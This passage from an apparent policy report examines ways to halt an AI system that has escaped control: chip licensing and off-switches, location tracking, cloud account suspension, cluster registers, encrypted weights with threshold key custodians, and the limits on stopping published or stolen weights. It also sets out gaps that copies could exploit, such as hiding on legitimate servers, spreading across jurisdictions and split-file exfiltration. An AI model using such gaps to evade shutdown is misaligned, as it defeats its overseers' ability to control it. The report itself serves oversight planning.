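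In the running example, one licensing authority could stop all 18 clusters if every chip had an off-switch and took its licenses from that authority. This would work even if the operator had lost control or refused to cooperate. Anthropic runs its models on three different kinds of chip, so stopping a service like that might require three authorities to act. If one refused, the clusters using the chips it licenses would keep running.

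When copies run on unknown hardware, the authority would have to know which chips to refuse licenses to, though it would not have to find them. A copy hidden on a legitimate company's servers would run under that company's licenses. The authority might then have to refuse licenses to everyone who couldn't show what their chips were doing. Petrie suggests that later designs could license particular models instead of all work on a chip.

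### NVIDIA's objections and the US bills

In August 2025, NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company argues that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and notes that its chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

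NVIDIA's warning about a single point of failure is partly justified. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. The warning about secret controls is less relevant to a published design that buyers know about. Petrie also argued in 2024 that licensing could benefit chip makers by letting them sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

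US lawmakers have since concentrated on locating chips. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking the location of exported AI chips or checking inventories of them. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add the act to the annual defense bill, and he was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not passed the defense bill as of December 4.

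The version that a House committee approved in March gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the methods, which can include periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled visit. The requirement also applies only to chips in foreign countries, so it would not help anyone find a copy inside the United States.

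One possible way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 0.2 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than about 20 miles away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that 20 miles is about the best accuracy available, which isn't enough to tell neighboring data centers apart. The method also can't show who is using a chip.

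The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the world's stock.

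Investigators can use tracking to decide where to look, but neither the bill nor NVIDIA's tool would let anyone turn off a chip. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the license before it could connect.

### Closing a cloud account

Cloud companies can already turn off a machine they rent out without the customer's password, because they control the layer beneath the customer's software. Ansari classifies refusing service as ready for use because cloud companies routinely suspend accounts.

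In the running example, three companies would each have to turn off six clusters. They could do this even if the model's operator had lost its passwords or refused to help. If each company acted within an hour 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so 86 percent of the time.

If one company refused, its six clusters would keep running, and the routers would send users to them. The authorities would need a court order against that company, or someone to cut both the outside and backup power in its two regions. Perez proposes letting authorities order a stop at the level of infrastructure in an emergency, and creating a legal duty to maintain the means of stopping an AI system at each site where a halt is possible.

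Such a law would help only where the government could enforce it. A company based in the country might carry out an order in all its regions. In June 2026 Amazon revoked access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide, although at Anthropic's request. If one of the three companies were foreign and its government objected, the shutdown would depend on diplomacy, even if the other two had acted within minutes.

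A cloud company can also isolate a customer's machines without halting them, which preserves the contents of memory for investigators. The company can still halt the machines later, as long as it hasn't cut the separate network it uses to manage them.

Closing an account doesn't prevent the customer from opening another one elsewhere, and it doesn't affect servers the customer owns. Cloud companies can therefore stop a known service much more easily than they can stop copies on unknown machines.

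### Finding copies through customer checks and registers

Identity checks could help investigators trace a copy to whoever rented its machines, and could slow regrowth. In the earlier example, 18 copies each started 1.2 new ones an hour, and a team that stopped each copy after an hour on average had only about a 4 percent chance of stopping them all. If the copies needed rented machines and identity checks halved the rate of new ones, the team would be certain to stop them all eventually.

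Ansari warns that a customer turned away by one company can spread the work across several others or move to another country. To prevent this, cloud companies would need to share information, which raises privacy concerns. Identity checks would also miss anyone using a hijacked account, because the company would have checked the account's real owner.

New US export rules already require more information about who uses chips abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, to keep Chinese companies from using them remotely. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a server seller whose Malaysian customers had passed background checks and now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Records from these checks could help locate a copy of an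 AI system, although the rules were not written for that purpose.

Investigators could use a register of large clusters to work out which buildings to check. A US executive order of 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters that had very fast internal networks and could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a format common in AI training, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 H100s. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

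That is far too high to find single copies. The table is based on the 2025 stock, equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and an assumed 32 H100s per copy of Kimi K3.

| Smallest cluster on the register | Most clusters it could list | Copies of Kimi K3 that could fit in an unlisted cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 157 | About 3,100 |
| 1,000 H100s | 15,700 | 31 |
| 32 H100s | 490,000 | None |

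A threshold of 1,000 H100s might be a workable compromise, since the actual number of entries would be well below the maximum. Investigators would still have to find out which clusters were running the model. If a building's owner refused to tell them, they might have to inspect the building or switch it off without knowing whether the model was running there.

### Keeping the weights locked

Every new copy has to load the weights, so whoever controls the file can limit regrowth. An operator can encrypt the stored weights and give the decryption key only to approved machines. Some chips, including the H100, already have most of what this requires. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware is genuine and signs a report on its state. A key service checks the report and sends the decryption key to a protected part of the machine,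 which even the machine's owner normally can't read.

Withholding the decryption key keeps a stopped copy from restarting, but it doesn't halt a running copy, because the weights are already in its memory. Preventing restarts makes other ways of stopping the system much more effective. If no new copies can start and each of the 18 clusters runs for an hour on average before a team stops it, the chance that all of them are off within ten hours is 99.9 percent, compared with 94 percent if each copy could start another every two hours.

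When the operator wants to stop its own system, only the key service has to act, by withholding the decryption key. An operator that refuses to stop the system, or an intruder who has taken over the operator's accounts, could keep supplying the key. Splitting the key among five custodians, any three of whom can together release it, guards against this. Three custodians then have to refuse to prevent a restart. If some custodians are in another country, its government might order them to keep releasing their shares, so their locations matter as much as their number.

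Ansari reports that the protected mode on current chips didn't yet support work spread across several chips, though NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would. Without that support, the method would not suit a model as large as Kimi K3. Makers of this technology also generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

A leak is less likely when fewer organizations hold a readable copy of the weights. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 4 percent with four organizations and 39 percent with 50. Operators can also limit how fast data leaves each cluster. At 10 megabits a second, Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes would take two weeks to copy out, but the same connection could still carry about 6,000 answers at once. But an intruder who controlled all 18 clusters could copy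 a different part of the file from each and finish in less than a day.

An operator could go further and destroy every copy of the decryption key. That would make the encrypted files useless, including forgotten backups, but it would also prevent investigators from studying the model. In July 2026, OpenAI encrypted its main research model and restricted access to it, which kept open the possibility of studying it.

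### Published and stolen weights

Encryption doesn't help once someone outside has a readable copy of the weights. Ansari notes that developers can't recall or repair a model after publishing it, and that other people can remove or forge the information that shows where it came from. A website that hosts the file can delete it, but that only stops new downloads from that site. Everyone who already has the file would have to delete it too. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99.9 percent of them deleted it, ten people would still have it, and any of them could publish it again.

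Stolen weights may have only one holder, but that person is unlikely to cooperate and may live in a country that won't force them to. The developer has no more power over these copies than anyone else. For a large model, the practical remedy is to prevent the holder from using enough hardware to run it. Cloud companies can do this now, and chip licenses might later. A holder who already owns suitable servers without off-switches could avoid both.

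Small models make even that unrealistic. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, covers specialized AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors for later research. Ansari cites a warning that controls strict enough to catch very small AI systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. A published model that runs on a gaming computer can therefore keep running even if every cloud company, chip maker and developer wants it stopped.
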